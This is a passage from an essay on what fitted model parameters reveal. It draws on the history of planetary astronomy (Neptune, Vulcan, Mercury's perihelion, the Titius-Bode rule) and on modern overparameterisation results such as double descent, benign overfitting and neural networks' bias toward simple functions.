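By the mid-1840s Uranus had drifted about two arcminutes from its calculated position. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier on the explanations that had been suggested, which included resistance from the ether, a large unseen satellite, an unknown planet, and a law of gravitation that held less strictly so far from the Sun. Le Verrier, and independently John Couch Adams in England, assumed an unknown planet and calculated where it would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position.

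An extra planet adds seven adjustable numbers to the model, and the single smooth curve of Uranus's discrepancy could not determine them all. Smith points out that it did not separately fix the new planet's mass and distance, and both men got these wrong, with orbits much too elongated and masses much too large. They got the direction right mostly because the observations happened to span the years around 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune. As with the fruit bill, the data fixed some features and left others to the modeller's choice. Evidence from outside the fit settled the matter. Neptune showed a disk in the telescope, the motion of its moon Triton gave its mass, and astronomers found small disturbances in Saturn's motion that Neptune had been causing all along.

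Le Verrier then went back to Mercury. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes his aim as finding out whether the model of the solar system still lacked something, not just predicting positions as precisely as possible. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that he had 397 positions of Mercury measured in Paris between 1801 and 1842. He also had records of Mercury's transits across the Sun. In 1859 he announced that Mercury's perihelion advanced by about 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. Newcomb later raised this to 43.

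| Source of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the astronomers' reference point | 5025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Pull of the other planets, and the Sun's slight flattening | 10.0 |
| Total from these sources | 5557.2 |
| Observed | 5599.7 |
| Left over | 42.6 ± 0.9 |

These are twentieth-century values, listed in Berche and Medina, but the problem was the same in 1859. Le Verrier proposed that there was matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a planet, which people named Vulcan. After the discovery of Neptune, this was a reasonable guess, and Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* argues that the case for Vulcan seemed too strong for failed searches to overturn. A French physician named Lescarbault reported a sighting in 1859, and two American astronomers reported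 others in 1878, but nobody confirmed them.

Vulcan could match Mercury's 43 arcseconds about as well as Neptune matched the drift of Uranus. A planet with an adjustable mass and orbit can easily account for one unexplained number. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed about 1.6 times the mass of Mercury, and that people would then probably have seen it in antiquity. Vulcan would also have disturbed the other planets.

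### A slightly different exponent

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, went through the failed explanations and tried changing the law instead. The theorem about perihelia makes the calculation short. An advance of 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Each orbit contributes 180*d* degrees, or 648,000*d* arcseconds, so

*d* = 0.104 / 648,000 ≈ 0.00000016

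and the exponent would be 2.00000016. Hall also checked that the change would leave the tilt of Mercury's orbit alone and would hardly affect its period.

Newcomb needed accurate tables, so he adopted Hall's correction and applied it to all four inner planets. Hall had chosen it to match Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but it also agreed with the other three planets to within the errors of the time. Those errors were large enough to make this a weak test. Venus's orbit, for example, is so round that its perihelion is hard to locate, and Newcomb's discrepancy for it was 10.6 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 36.5.

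The Moon was a better test because it orbits the Earth about 1,340 times a century. Hall's exponent would move its perigee by about 139 extra arcseconds in that time. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to show that the exponent could differ from 2 by at most 0.00000004, a quarter of the difference Mercury required. Berche and Medina write that the new exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. Later measurements confirm this, but in the 1890s only the Moon's motion was known precisely enough to reveal the problem with Hall's exponent.

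Hall's value of *d* had been free to come out as anything. Albert Einstein's explanation of November 1915, from the general theory of relativity, had no such freedom. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021) gives the formula for the advance in one revolution, in radians:

ε = 24π³*a*² / (*T*²*c*²(1 − *e*²))

Here *a* is half the long axis of the orbit, *T* is the period, *e* is the eccentricity (how elongated the orbit is) and *c* is the speed of light. Astronomers already knew all four values from other measurements. For Mercury the formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits. Two years earlier Einstein had made the same calculation with a previous version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, with no parameter he could adjust to raise the result to 43.

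A sceptic could point out that Einstein knew the answer in advance and kept changing the theory until November 1915, and that a parameter count leaves out the flexibility a theorist gains by discarding versions that fail. The other planets are therefore more persuasive evidence. Einstein's formula gave about 4 arcseconds for the Earth and 1 for Mars, while astronomers at the time had 11 and 9. Einstein replied that those two orbits are too nearly circular for the observations to carry much weight.

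| Planet | Advance from Hall's exponent | Advance from general relativity | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.1 |
| Venus | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.65 |
| Earth | 10.45 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| Mars | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

The numbers are from Smith and are in arcseconds per century beyond the Newtonian prediction. Both explanations match Mercury, whose orbit astronomers were trying to explain, but Hall's is off by a factor of two to four for the other planets. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* puts the precision of the Mercury figure at about 0.1%, based on radar observations between 1966 and 1990.

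Hall had also worried that the 43 arcseconds rested entirely on transits, and wanted someone to confirm the figure from ordinary measurements of position. Constantin (2011), in *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance*, did a version of this with a least-squares fit to the positions Le Verrier had used, and got 42.8 arcseconds.

### The same number from different phenomena

The philosopher William Harper thinks agreement of this kind made Newton's theory so convincing. In *Isaac Newton's Scientific Method* (2011), he argues that Newton wanted a theory to make correct predictions and also to have parameters that could be measured accurately from the phenomena it explains. Measurements of the same parameter from different phenomena should agree.

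The masses of the planets show why this matters so much. Each planet's contribution to Mercury's advance is almost proportional to that planet's mass, so the total is a sum of unknown masses multiplied by known amounts, like the bill for apples and pears. Nobody could work out the mass of Venus from Mercury's perihelion alone. Astronomers could even have removed the 43 arcseconds by assuming that Venus was about 15% heavier. But Venus also pulls on the Earth and Mars. Smith notes that before space flight, astronomers got its mass mainly from an irregularity in the motion of Mars, and that the same mass then accounted for its effects on Mercury and the Earth. A mass 15% larger would not have fit all of these motions.

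Jean d'Alembert had done something similar in 1749 with the Moon. He worked out its mass from a small 18-year wobble in the Earth's axis, then used that mass to derive the 26,000-year wobble. About twenty years later Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the same mass to the tides, again successfully. The coefficients of the ninth-degree polynomial that fitted the spring have no such use outside the ten readings, and changing one would spoil only the fit to those readings.

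Hall's proposal also failed by Harper's standard, because Mercury and the Moon gave different values for what was supposed to be one exponent. Harper also argues, in *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022), that Newton's own method supports the move to Einstein's theory.

All of these measurements assume Newton's laws, but that shared assumption would not by itself make them agree. In the training runs on the fruit bill, the shared penalty produced agreement whatever apples really cost. If the law of gravity were wrong, however, estimates of Venus's mass based on the motion of Mars would generally differ from those based on the motion of Mercury. Once the measurements were good enough, the results from Mercury and the Moon did conflict.

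### Where the remaining errors came from

Smith starts from the fact that for most of the two centuries after the *Principia*, astronomers knew of at least one motion that did not match Newton's theory. If a mismatch were enough to refute the theory, they should have abandoned it. They could always suppose that the calculation left out some force, since the theory did not require every force to be known. But that reasoning could easily become an excuse for keeping any theory.

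In Smith's account, astronomers calculated the motions as if Newton's law were exact and their list of forces complete, subtracted the result from the observations, and looked for a pattern in what remained. They then had to find a physical source for the pattern, and the source had to have other effects that they could check. This requirement kept them from explaining away every discrepancy with an invented cause. Neptune met it, but Vulcan did not. When a source met the requirement, they added it to the calculation and repeated the process with the smaller errors that were left.

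Most of the sources of discrepancy were less dramatic than a new planet. Jupiter and Saturn deviate from their simple orbits over a cycle of nearly 900 years, Saturn by as much as a degree. In 1785 Laplace traced this to details that astronomers had known about for centuries, including how far and in which direction each orbit departs from a circle. He needed a longer calculation but no new parameter. The explanation gives some understanding because it covers cases that nobody has observed. For example, the effect would be smaller if the centres of the two orbits were closer together.

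The best example is the Moon. Brown's theory of its motion, published in 1919, contained more than 1,400 terms that Brown had derived from gravity, plus one, which he called the Great Empirical Term, that he added only to make the theory fit. Without it, the Moon strayed from its calculated position by up to 15 arcseconds, in a cycle of about 225 years. One possible reason was that the Earth's rotation was irregular. Astronomers at the time used that rotation as their clock, and an error in the clock would make every body appear ahead of or behind its calculated position in proportion to its speed across the sky.

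In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones tested whether variations in the Earth's rotation explained the remaining errors in the Moon's predicted position. The Moon moves about three times as fast across the sky as Mercury, so Mercury should show the same wave of errors at a third of the size. It did, and so did Venus and the Sun on their own scales. Atomic clocks later confirmed that the Earth's rotation varies. Hundreds of the terms in these calculations were large enough to have hidden the match if Brown or Newcomb had got them wrong. Smith concludes that the case for the theory was stronger than it would have been if Brown had matched the Moon at the first attempt. Astronomers set masses and orbits by least squares, so a perfect match always leaves some doubt about how much of it is curve-fitting. Fitting polynomials would not have left errors that could be traced to changes in the Earth's rotation.

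The method can find patterns that aren't real. A discrepancy in the orbit of Venus that Newcomb took seriously disappeared when someone recalculated it in the 1950s. Astronomers also spent years looking for another planet to explain errors in Uranus's motion, which vanished in 1993 after a spacecraft had provided a better mass for Neptune. The method also doesn't specify how long to keep looking for another explanation before blaming the law. With Mercury it took 56 years, and by then Einstein had a replacement.

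Since general relativity replaced Newton's law, two hundred years of close fits cannot have established that the law was exactly true, or that gravity is a force acting across empty space, which general relativity denies. But Smith observes that the particular causes astronomers had identified survived. Neptune is still the reason Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, and the shapes of their orbits are still the reason the motions of Jupiter and Saturn vary. General relativity gives nearly the same answers as Newton's law where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, so the old calculations remain good to a known accuracy. Even the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession that Newton's law left unexplained were found by subtracting the 532 arcseconds that the law attributes to the pull of the other planets.

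### Circles on circles

Before Kepler, astronomers described planetary motion with circles. A planet moved round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved round a larger one. In principle, one can keep going and put a third circle on the second and a fourth on the third. If the circles turn at whole-number multiples of some basic speed, in either direction, the position of the planet at time *t* is

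*z*(*t*) = Σ *R*ₖ e^(i(*k*ω*t* + φₖ))

where *R*ₖ is the radius of circle *k*, φₖ is its starting angle, and the complex number *z* stands for a point on a plane. This is a Fourier series, and with enough terms it comes as close as anyone likes to any continuous path that repeats. Each circle has two adjustable numbers, and each recorded position supplies two. Ten circles can therefore pass exactly through any ten positions recorded at equal intervals over one cycle, much as the polynomial did with the spring. People who draw von Neumann's elephant use much the same technique.

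In a 1960 paper on the mathematical power of epicyclic astronomy, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that if enough circles can reproduce almost any orbit, including ones that no planet could follow, then their fit to the real orbits is almost no evidence of why planets move as they do. An astronomer with unlimited circles would have fitted the orbit of Uranus by adding another circle, and so would never have found Neptune.

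Hanson's argument is about what circles can do, and doesn't describe how ancient astronomers, who did not keep adding circles until everything fitted, used them. Ptolemy, whose system lasted some 1,400 years, gave most of the planets a single epicycle each, on an off-centre main circle. This model was fairly inflexible, and its predictions contained real errors.

In Ptolemy's models of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always points the same way as the line from the Earth to the average position of the Sun. Ptolemy couldn't explain this, but Copernicus recognised that these epicycles are the Earth's own yearly motion, which an observer on the Earth sees added to the motion of every planet. Astronomers could therefore learn something true about the solar system from the parameters of a model with the wrong structure, because the same feature appeared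 in three separate fits, but they needed a different theory to recognise what the feature was.

### A rule with three parameters

If having few parameters were enough, the Titius-Bode rule would be one of the great laws of astronomy. Two eighteenth-century German astronomers, Johann Titius and Johann Bode, made it known. It gives the distances of the planets from the Sun, in astronomical units (the Earth's distance), as

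distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ

with *k* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception, for which one leaves out the second term.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
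| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The Titius-Bode rule has three adjustable numbers, plus the special treatment of Mercury and the decision to leave a gap after Mars. Titius and Bode fitted it to six planets. William Herschel then discovered Uranus within about 2% of the next distance, and twenty years later Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, almost exactly in the gap. Neither object had been used to fit the rule. Anyone judging by parameter count, fit and success with new data would have had to rate the rule highly in 1801.

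The Titius–Bode rule puts Neptune nearly 30% too far from the Sun. Le Verrier and Adams both started by assuming a distance close to the rule's, which is part of the reason their orbits for Neptune were wrong. Applying the rule to Pluto instead, at 39.5 AU, would improve the fit, but a rule that can skip any planet that doesn't fit has more than three parameters.

Newton's theory differs most clearly from the Titius-Bode rule in what astronomers could do when a prediction failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they could calculate what mass, in what place, would pull it that way, and then look for it. They had no such way to investigate the rule's failure when Neptune was not at the distance it predicted. The 0.3 in the rule does not represent a physical quantity and cannot be measured independently, and the rule cannot be used to calculate where Saturn would be if Jupiter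 were heavier.

Mitra and others are right that we learn about nature from Newtonian gravitation in a way that we do not from a flexible curve, but the small number of parameters explains only part of this. Having few parameters meant that the law could fail, and a match with a law that could have failed is evidence of a real regularity. The Titius-Bode rule provided this kind of evidence too, but astronomers could also interpret the masses and distances in Newton's theory, because they found the same quantities in other motions and because the theory's errors repeatedly led them to things they could check. Neither reason requires a small number of parameters, as the 200 asteroid masses in the modern models show, although every added parameter needs some observation that would expose a wrong value.

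## Why a parameter count can mislead, and why oversized models can predict well

Some critics of the argument against overparameterised models point out that a parameter count does not measure how wide a range of data a model can fit. Others point out that models with far more parameters than observations often predict new data well, which would be odd if their fitted structure came only from the modeller's assumptions.

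### One parameter that can fit anything

In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published a formula with a single parameter that comes as close as anyone likes to any finite set of points. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains a version of it:

*f*(*x*) = sin²(2^(*x*τ) × arcsin √α)

Here *x* is the position of a reading in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is a whole number that sets the precision, and α is the only parameter. By choosing α, Boué used the formula to reproduce drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

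The trick is easier to see without the sine. Suppose the three readings are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875, which in binary are 0.101, 0.010 and 0.111. Writing their digits one after another gives 0.101010111, or 0.669921875 in decimal, and this number is the parameter. Its first three binary digits give the first reading. Multiplying it by 8 moves the binary point three places to the right, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.010111, which begins with the second reading. Repeating both steps gives the third. In Boué's formula, the sine has the same effect as dropping the whole-number part, because a sine repeats after every full turn.

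The parameter is therefore the data file written as one long number. Fifty readings of eight binary digits each need 400 binary digits, or about 120 decimal digits, and a thousand readings need about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué also encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in a parameter of about 230 digits. The formula reproduced all 95, but its output was random from the next day onwards.

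The slope of the line in the spring experiment needs far less precision than Boué's α. If the experimenter rounds the slope to three digits, no prediction for the ten weights moves by more than half a millimetre, whereas rounding α to three digits would lose every reading after the first. Fermi asked Dyson how many arbitrary parameters his calculation used, which is a good question as long as a few digits of each parameter are enough. Otherwise one also has to ask how precisely the modeller had to set them.

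### Five parameters that act like two and a half

A parameter count can also make a model look more flexible than it is. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty limits some combinations of parameters much more than others.

Any linear model has a set of directions in parameter space, at right angles to each other, that affect the predictions independently. The singular value of a direction is the size of the change in the fitted predictions when the parameters move one unit in that direction. We write *s* for its square. The fruit bill had one direction with *s* = 5 and another, its null space, with *s* = 0.

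Now let *y* be the part of the measurements that one direction can reproduce. Moving a distance *c* along it changes the predictions by √*s* × *c*, so ridge regression minimises

(√*s* × *c* − *y*)² + λ*c*²

The minimum is at *c* = √*s* × *y* / (*s* + λ), where the prediction is *s*/(*s* + λ) times *y*. The prediction equals *y* when there is no penalty, and a penalty shrinks it toward zero. For the fruit bill and a penalty of 1, the fraction is 5/6, so the model predicts a bill of 4.17 euros instead of 5.

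Adding up the fractions gives the effective number of parameters:

effective number = Σ *s*/(*s* + λ)

Take a model with five parameters and squared singular values of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Squared singular value | Fraction with penalty 0.01 | Fraction with penalty 1 | Fraction with penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
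| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Effective number | 4.40 | 2.50 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 1, the five parameters count as two and a half effective parameters. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, applies the same formula to neural networks, replacing *s* with the curvature of the error in each direction. One group of researchers found in 2020 that, by this measure, large networks had fewer effective parameters after training than small ones. Wilson warns that rewriting the same model in different units changes the measure, and that it is easy to construct cases where a lower number does not go with better predictions.

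A low effective number is a fair reply to the complaint that a model could have matched anything. It doesn't follow that a person can interpret all five parameters. In the last row, with a penalty of 1, the fit goes 1% of the way that the data indicate, so a value near zero there comes almost entirely from the penalty. In the top row 99% of the value comes from the data. The separate fractions are therefore more useful than their sum to anyone who wants to interpret the model. (When the values of *s* spread over many powers of ten, as they do here, modellers call the model sloppy.)

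### Many settings, one function

In some models the surplus parameters make no difference to any prediction. Baldi (2024), in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, starts with a chain of weights that multiply the input one after another, so the output is the input times *P*, the product of the weights. A single example with an input of 2 and a correct output of 12 fixes *P* at 6, whether the chain has three weights or a million. With three, the weights could be (1, 2, 3), (6, 1, 1) or (−2, −3, 1).

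The exact fits to the fruit bill gave different predictions for other baskets, whereas the settings of Baldi's chain give the same output for every input. It therefore doesn't matter for prediction which setting training produces, but it matters a good deal for interpretation. No further data on inputs and outputs could show whether the second weight is 2 or −3, although the data determine the product of the weights as well as they would determine the slope of a line.

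Baldi concludes that the old rule, which requires at least as many training examples as parameters, is completely wrong for deep networks. Baldi's examples do break the rule, but in the simplest one the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. In ordinary networks, the parameters can also vary in ways that change the predictions without hurting the fit. Wilson describes experiments in which researchers trained the same network several times and found paths through the parameter space that connected the results, with almost no training error along the way. Settings on such a path compute different functions and give different predictions for new inputs. So when many settings fit the data equally well, some compute the same function and others make different predictions about the world.

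### What counts as an observation

The number of observations is no easier to define than the number of parameters. Take a language model with ten billion parameters, trained on a million books of 100,000 words each. It has 10,000 times as many parameters as books, but only a tenth as many parameters as words. Wilson remarks that many large language models are not overparameterised, which is true if each token (a word or piece of a word that the model learns to predict) counts as an observation. But the words of a book are not independent observations. Castro and colleagues had the same problem with their growth curves, where hundreds of readings contained about five independent pieces of information.

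Whether a model has more parameters than data can depend on whether the data are counted in photographs or in pixels. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both counts matter. It studies diffusion models, which generate images. During training, a computer adds random noise to photographs and adjusts the model to predict the noise. The group used up to 8,192 photographs of faces, each with 1,024 pixels, and networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters. With all 8,192 photographs, a network with a million parameters would have about 120 parameters for each photograph, but only one for every eight pixels.

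They then combined each photograph with several noise patterns, so a thousand photographs with ten patterns each gave 10,000 training pairs. In a simplified network they could analyse mathematically, the size needed to fit all the pairs exactly grew with the number of pairs. The error on new photographs began to rise at a much smaller size, which depended on the number of photographs and not on the number of patterns. Extra noise patterns made the data harder to fit without adding much information about faces.

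A modeller therefore has to count the observations that bear on a feature to know whether the data could determine it. Even a model with plenty of data for each parameter can have many parameter settings that fit equally well, as Baldi's chain does with any amount of data.

### Double descent

Even so, some networks have far more parameters than observations on any reasonable count, and many predict well. Statisticians traditionally explain prediction error in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain on average across fits to many fresh datasets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one dataset to the next. A model that is too rigid has high bias, and a model that follows every error in its data has high variance.

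Dubova and colleagues show what happens as a model grows by fitting four polynomials to the same noisy points around a cubic curve. The degree-1 polynomial is a straight line and can't follow the bends. The degree-3 polynomial has the right shape and predicts well. The degree-20 polynomial swings up and down between the points, and would swing in different places if fitted to new points. This is ordinary overfitting. But the degree-1,000 polynomial is smooth again, and its prediction error is low, like that of the cubic. The pattern is called double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls a second time.

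Prediction is usually worst near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough freedom to fit every observation exactly. The ninth-degree polynomial in the spring experiment was at this threshold, so only one curve could fit all the data. Beyond the threshold, many curves fit exactly, and a fitting method that leads to small coefficients can avoid the wild ones.

For linear regression there is a formula. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states it for inputs that are independent and equally strong, when the modeller takes the exact fit with the smallest squared length. Let γ be the number of parameters per observation, *B* the squared length of the true parameters and σ² the variance of the measurement errors. For large models with γ above 1, the expected squared distance between the prediction and the true value is

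*B*(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The first term is the squared bias, which arises because the observations cover only a fraction 1/γ of the directions in parameter space and the rule about length sets the rest to zero. The second term is the variance, which becomes very large when γ is close to 1. Below the threshold there is no bias, and the variance is σ²γ/(1 − γ). With *B* = 4 and σ² = 1, these formulas give the following errors.

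| Parameters per observation | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The error falls a second time, from more than 10 to 3, but it stays above the small model's error and then rises again. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 4. As Zhao notes, very large models of this kind always end up no better than that, and double descent does not mean that larger models always predict better. The formula also implies a problem for interpretation, because at ten parameters per observation, each fitted parameter is on average only a tenth of its true value.

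Because the formula contains σ², the peak should be higher for noisier data. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reports that double descent in deep networks also became more pronounced as experimenters increased the share of wrong labels. There is no complete theory for deep networks yet. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous results for linear regression and a few related models. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, explain the pattern as a phase transition in training.

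### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

Real inputs are rarely equally strong, and this can make an oversized model predict much better than the formula suggests. Suppose a modeller has 100 observations of an output that depends on one input whose typical size is 1. The modeller also includes 10,000 irrelevant inputs, each of typical size 0.01, and chooses the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

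The model has about a hundred parameters per observation and reproduces every measurement error. For each observation, the squares of the irrelevant inputs add up to about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so together these inputs can absorb that observation's error with very small weights. On a new observation, the irrelevant inputs have values unrelated to the old ones, so their contributions mostly cancel. The remainder is about a tenth the size of a typical measurement error, which is about how far off ordinary regression on the one relevant input would be.

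The irrelevant inputs also shrink the parameter that matters, exactly as a ridge penalty of 1 would. The squared singular value for that parameter is about 100, so the fit gives it about 100/101 of the value that ordinary regression would. This is another case of implicit regularisation, produced by the inputs together with the rule that minimises squared length. If the output had depended on one of the 10,000 weak inputs instead, the same fit would have recovered only about 1% of that input's effect.

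Researchers call this benign overfitting. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it occurs in linear regression. Roughly, a few strong directions must carry the signal, and the noise must be spread over many weak ones. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) similarly describes how replacing one observation can change such a model noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average prediction error.

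These conditions are demanding. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites work on small networks trained on data with randomly flipped labels. Fitting the wrong labels did little harm when the number of input variables was at least on the order of *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of observations. For 100 observations, that is about 46,000 input variables, up to a constant factor. With a single input variable, the harm was limited but persisted.

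*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly always stores all the noise, whether or not its predictions suffer. Harmless and moderately harmful overfitting differ in how much of this noise affects predictions for new inputs. Anyone reading the parameters in the example above would find that 10,000 of the 10,001 record only measurement errors, even though the model predicts well.

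None of this contradicts the older mathematics of overfitting, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. The older theorems give guarantees for simple classes of models, or for methods that trade fit against simplicity, and they don't cover a flexible model that fits everything. Flexibility also doesn't always lead a model to overfit, which means treating chance fluctuations as real features. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts'"*, Daley, Resch and Spekkens (2024) describe comparing a quantum model with a classical one for an experiment on pairs of particles. The quantum model could match everything the classical one could, and more, but it did not overfit relative to the classical model in a version of the experiment where the classical model was sufficient.

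Implicit regularisation can also favour a bad solution. In the diffusion models that Urfin and colleagues studied, it worked as it does in regression, but it led towards a solution that reproduces the training photographs. The error on new photographs fell again after its peak, but only to a plateau above its earlier minimum. Large networks with a ridge penalty (in the mathematical model) or early stopping (in the experiments) did better than unregularised networks of any size. Having many parameters was useful there, but only in combination with deliberately chosen regularisation.

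### Networks that fit random labels

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues first reported the experiment that drew most attention to these questions in 2016. They trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels. With the correct labels, networks of the same kind fitted the training photographs and also recognised new ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which these enormous models are simple.

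For interpretation, the random-label network is like the ninth-degree polynomial fitted to ten random numbers. It fits its training data almost perfectly, as does the network trained on the true labels, and only testing on held-out photographs can tell the two apart.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent widely known in 2019, though physicists had described it thirty years earlier. Wilson argues that neither result is mysterious or special to neural networks, and reproduces the behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150. The fitting procedure penalises each squared coefficient, and the penalty grows by a constant factor with every degree. If that factor is 10, a ninth-degree coefficient is penalised 100 million times as heavily as a first-degree coefficient of the same size. The procedure fits a nearly straight line to points that lie along one, but it uses the higher terms to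 fit the noise when the data are pure noise.

Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it favours some solutions without ruling any out. On three problems with different amounts of data, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both an unpenalised one and a polynomial of degree two.

There is also a theorem that replaces the parameter count with something better. Before seeing the data, assign each possible fitted function a probability *P*, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. For errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and *n* independent observations, it is then true with probability at least 1 − δ that

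error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

If someone can compress the fitted model into *C* binary digits, then ln(1/*P*) can be about 0.69*C*. For 50,000 observations and a model that compresses to 1,000 digits, the last term is about 0.08, so the error on new data can exceed the training error by at most about eight percentage points. At 100,000 digits the term is 0.83, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the calculation. Boué's formula has only one parameter and fits a thousand readings perfectly, but it needs 8,000 binary digits to do so. That makes the term about 1.7, so the perfect fit guarantees nothing about new data. Wilson cites a related calculation that proved, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of new images from a standard collection.

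### A built-in preference for simple functions

The theorem applies to compressible networks, but it doesn't explain why training produces them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, investigated this question using a problem small enough to analyse thoroughly. The task was to learn a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. The team trained networks with more than 13,000 parameters on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64.

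After training, 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 20 billion billion, still fit the data exactly. For any given test string, half of them output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picks one at random will therefore be right about half the time, as Mingard and colleagues confirmed. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible target, all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs, so any method that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others.

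The networks did much better than chance when the target was simple, meaning that a compression program could describe its list of 128 outputs briefly. To find out why, the group gave networks random parameters 100 million times and recorded which functions came out. Simple functions came out far more often than complicated ones. This preference has to be strong to have any effect, because each additional binary digit of description doubles the number of available functions. In an ordinary network, the probability of any particular function roughly halves with each digit, so the two effects cancel and the network still has a realistic chance of producing a simple function.

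Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions dominated overall, and the networks predicted simple targets much worse than before. Both the original and modified networks did badly on complicated targets. Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

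This preference exists before training, so it does not come from gradient descent. Wilson reports supporting experiments in which researchers guessed parameters at random until a network fit its data, and got predictions competitive with those of trained networks. The training procedure determines which exact fit one gets in linear regression, but in neural networks it seems to matter less than how parameters translate into functions. Mingard and colleagues think training still adds useful preferences of its own, particularly in the largest models.

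### What successful prediction is evidence for

Premise 4 was that the choice among equally good fits expresses the modeller's assumptions and is not evidence about the system. Double descent adds to the doubt that the choice expresses those assumptions. Dubova and colleagues conclude from it that constraints on a model can arise from sources that reflect no preference the modeller has expressed. Such constraints can still have a large and consistent effect on the result.

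The effect is worth testing because of the no-free-lunch theorem. No inductive bias works for every target, so a bias that works for this one must suit it in some way. Suppose a network trained on half of Mingard's strings gets 58 of the other 64 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 220 billion attempts. The result is strong evidence that the target itself has the kind of regularity the network is biased towards. The evidence is weaker if the modeller tried many networks and reported only the best.

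So premise 4 is true of the choice when the modeller makes it, but the predictions can later provide evidence that the choice was good. Premise 5 defines interpretation as reading the model's features as evidence about the system, so it depends on which features those predictions test. They directly test the function the model computes, on inputs like the test inputs, but not individual parameters that could change without changing the function. Baldi's chain can keep predicting perfectly without anyone learning its second weight, and the 10,000 weak inputs in the regression are irrelevant however well the model predicts.

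Even the function is supported only where someone has tested it. Dubova and colleagues list as an open question how well such models work in entirely new settings. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that is smooth between its points may still be badly wrong for a weight on the spring outside the tested range. A model can also be consistently wrong within that range. When Mingard and colleagues trained an ordinary network from a thousand different starting points, it reached many different functions, and the most common one was typically simpler than the target. Someone who took that function as the rule behind the data would tend to miss the rule's exceptions, even after seeing all thousand runs.

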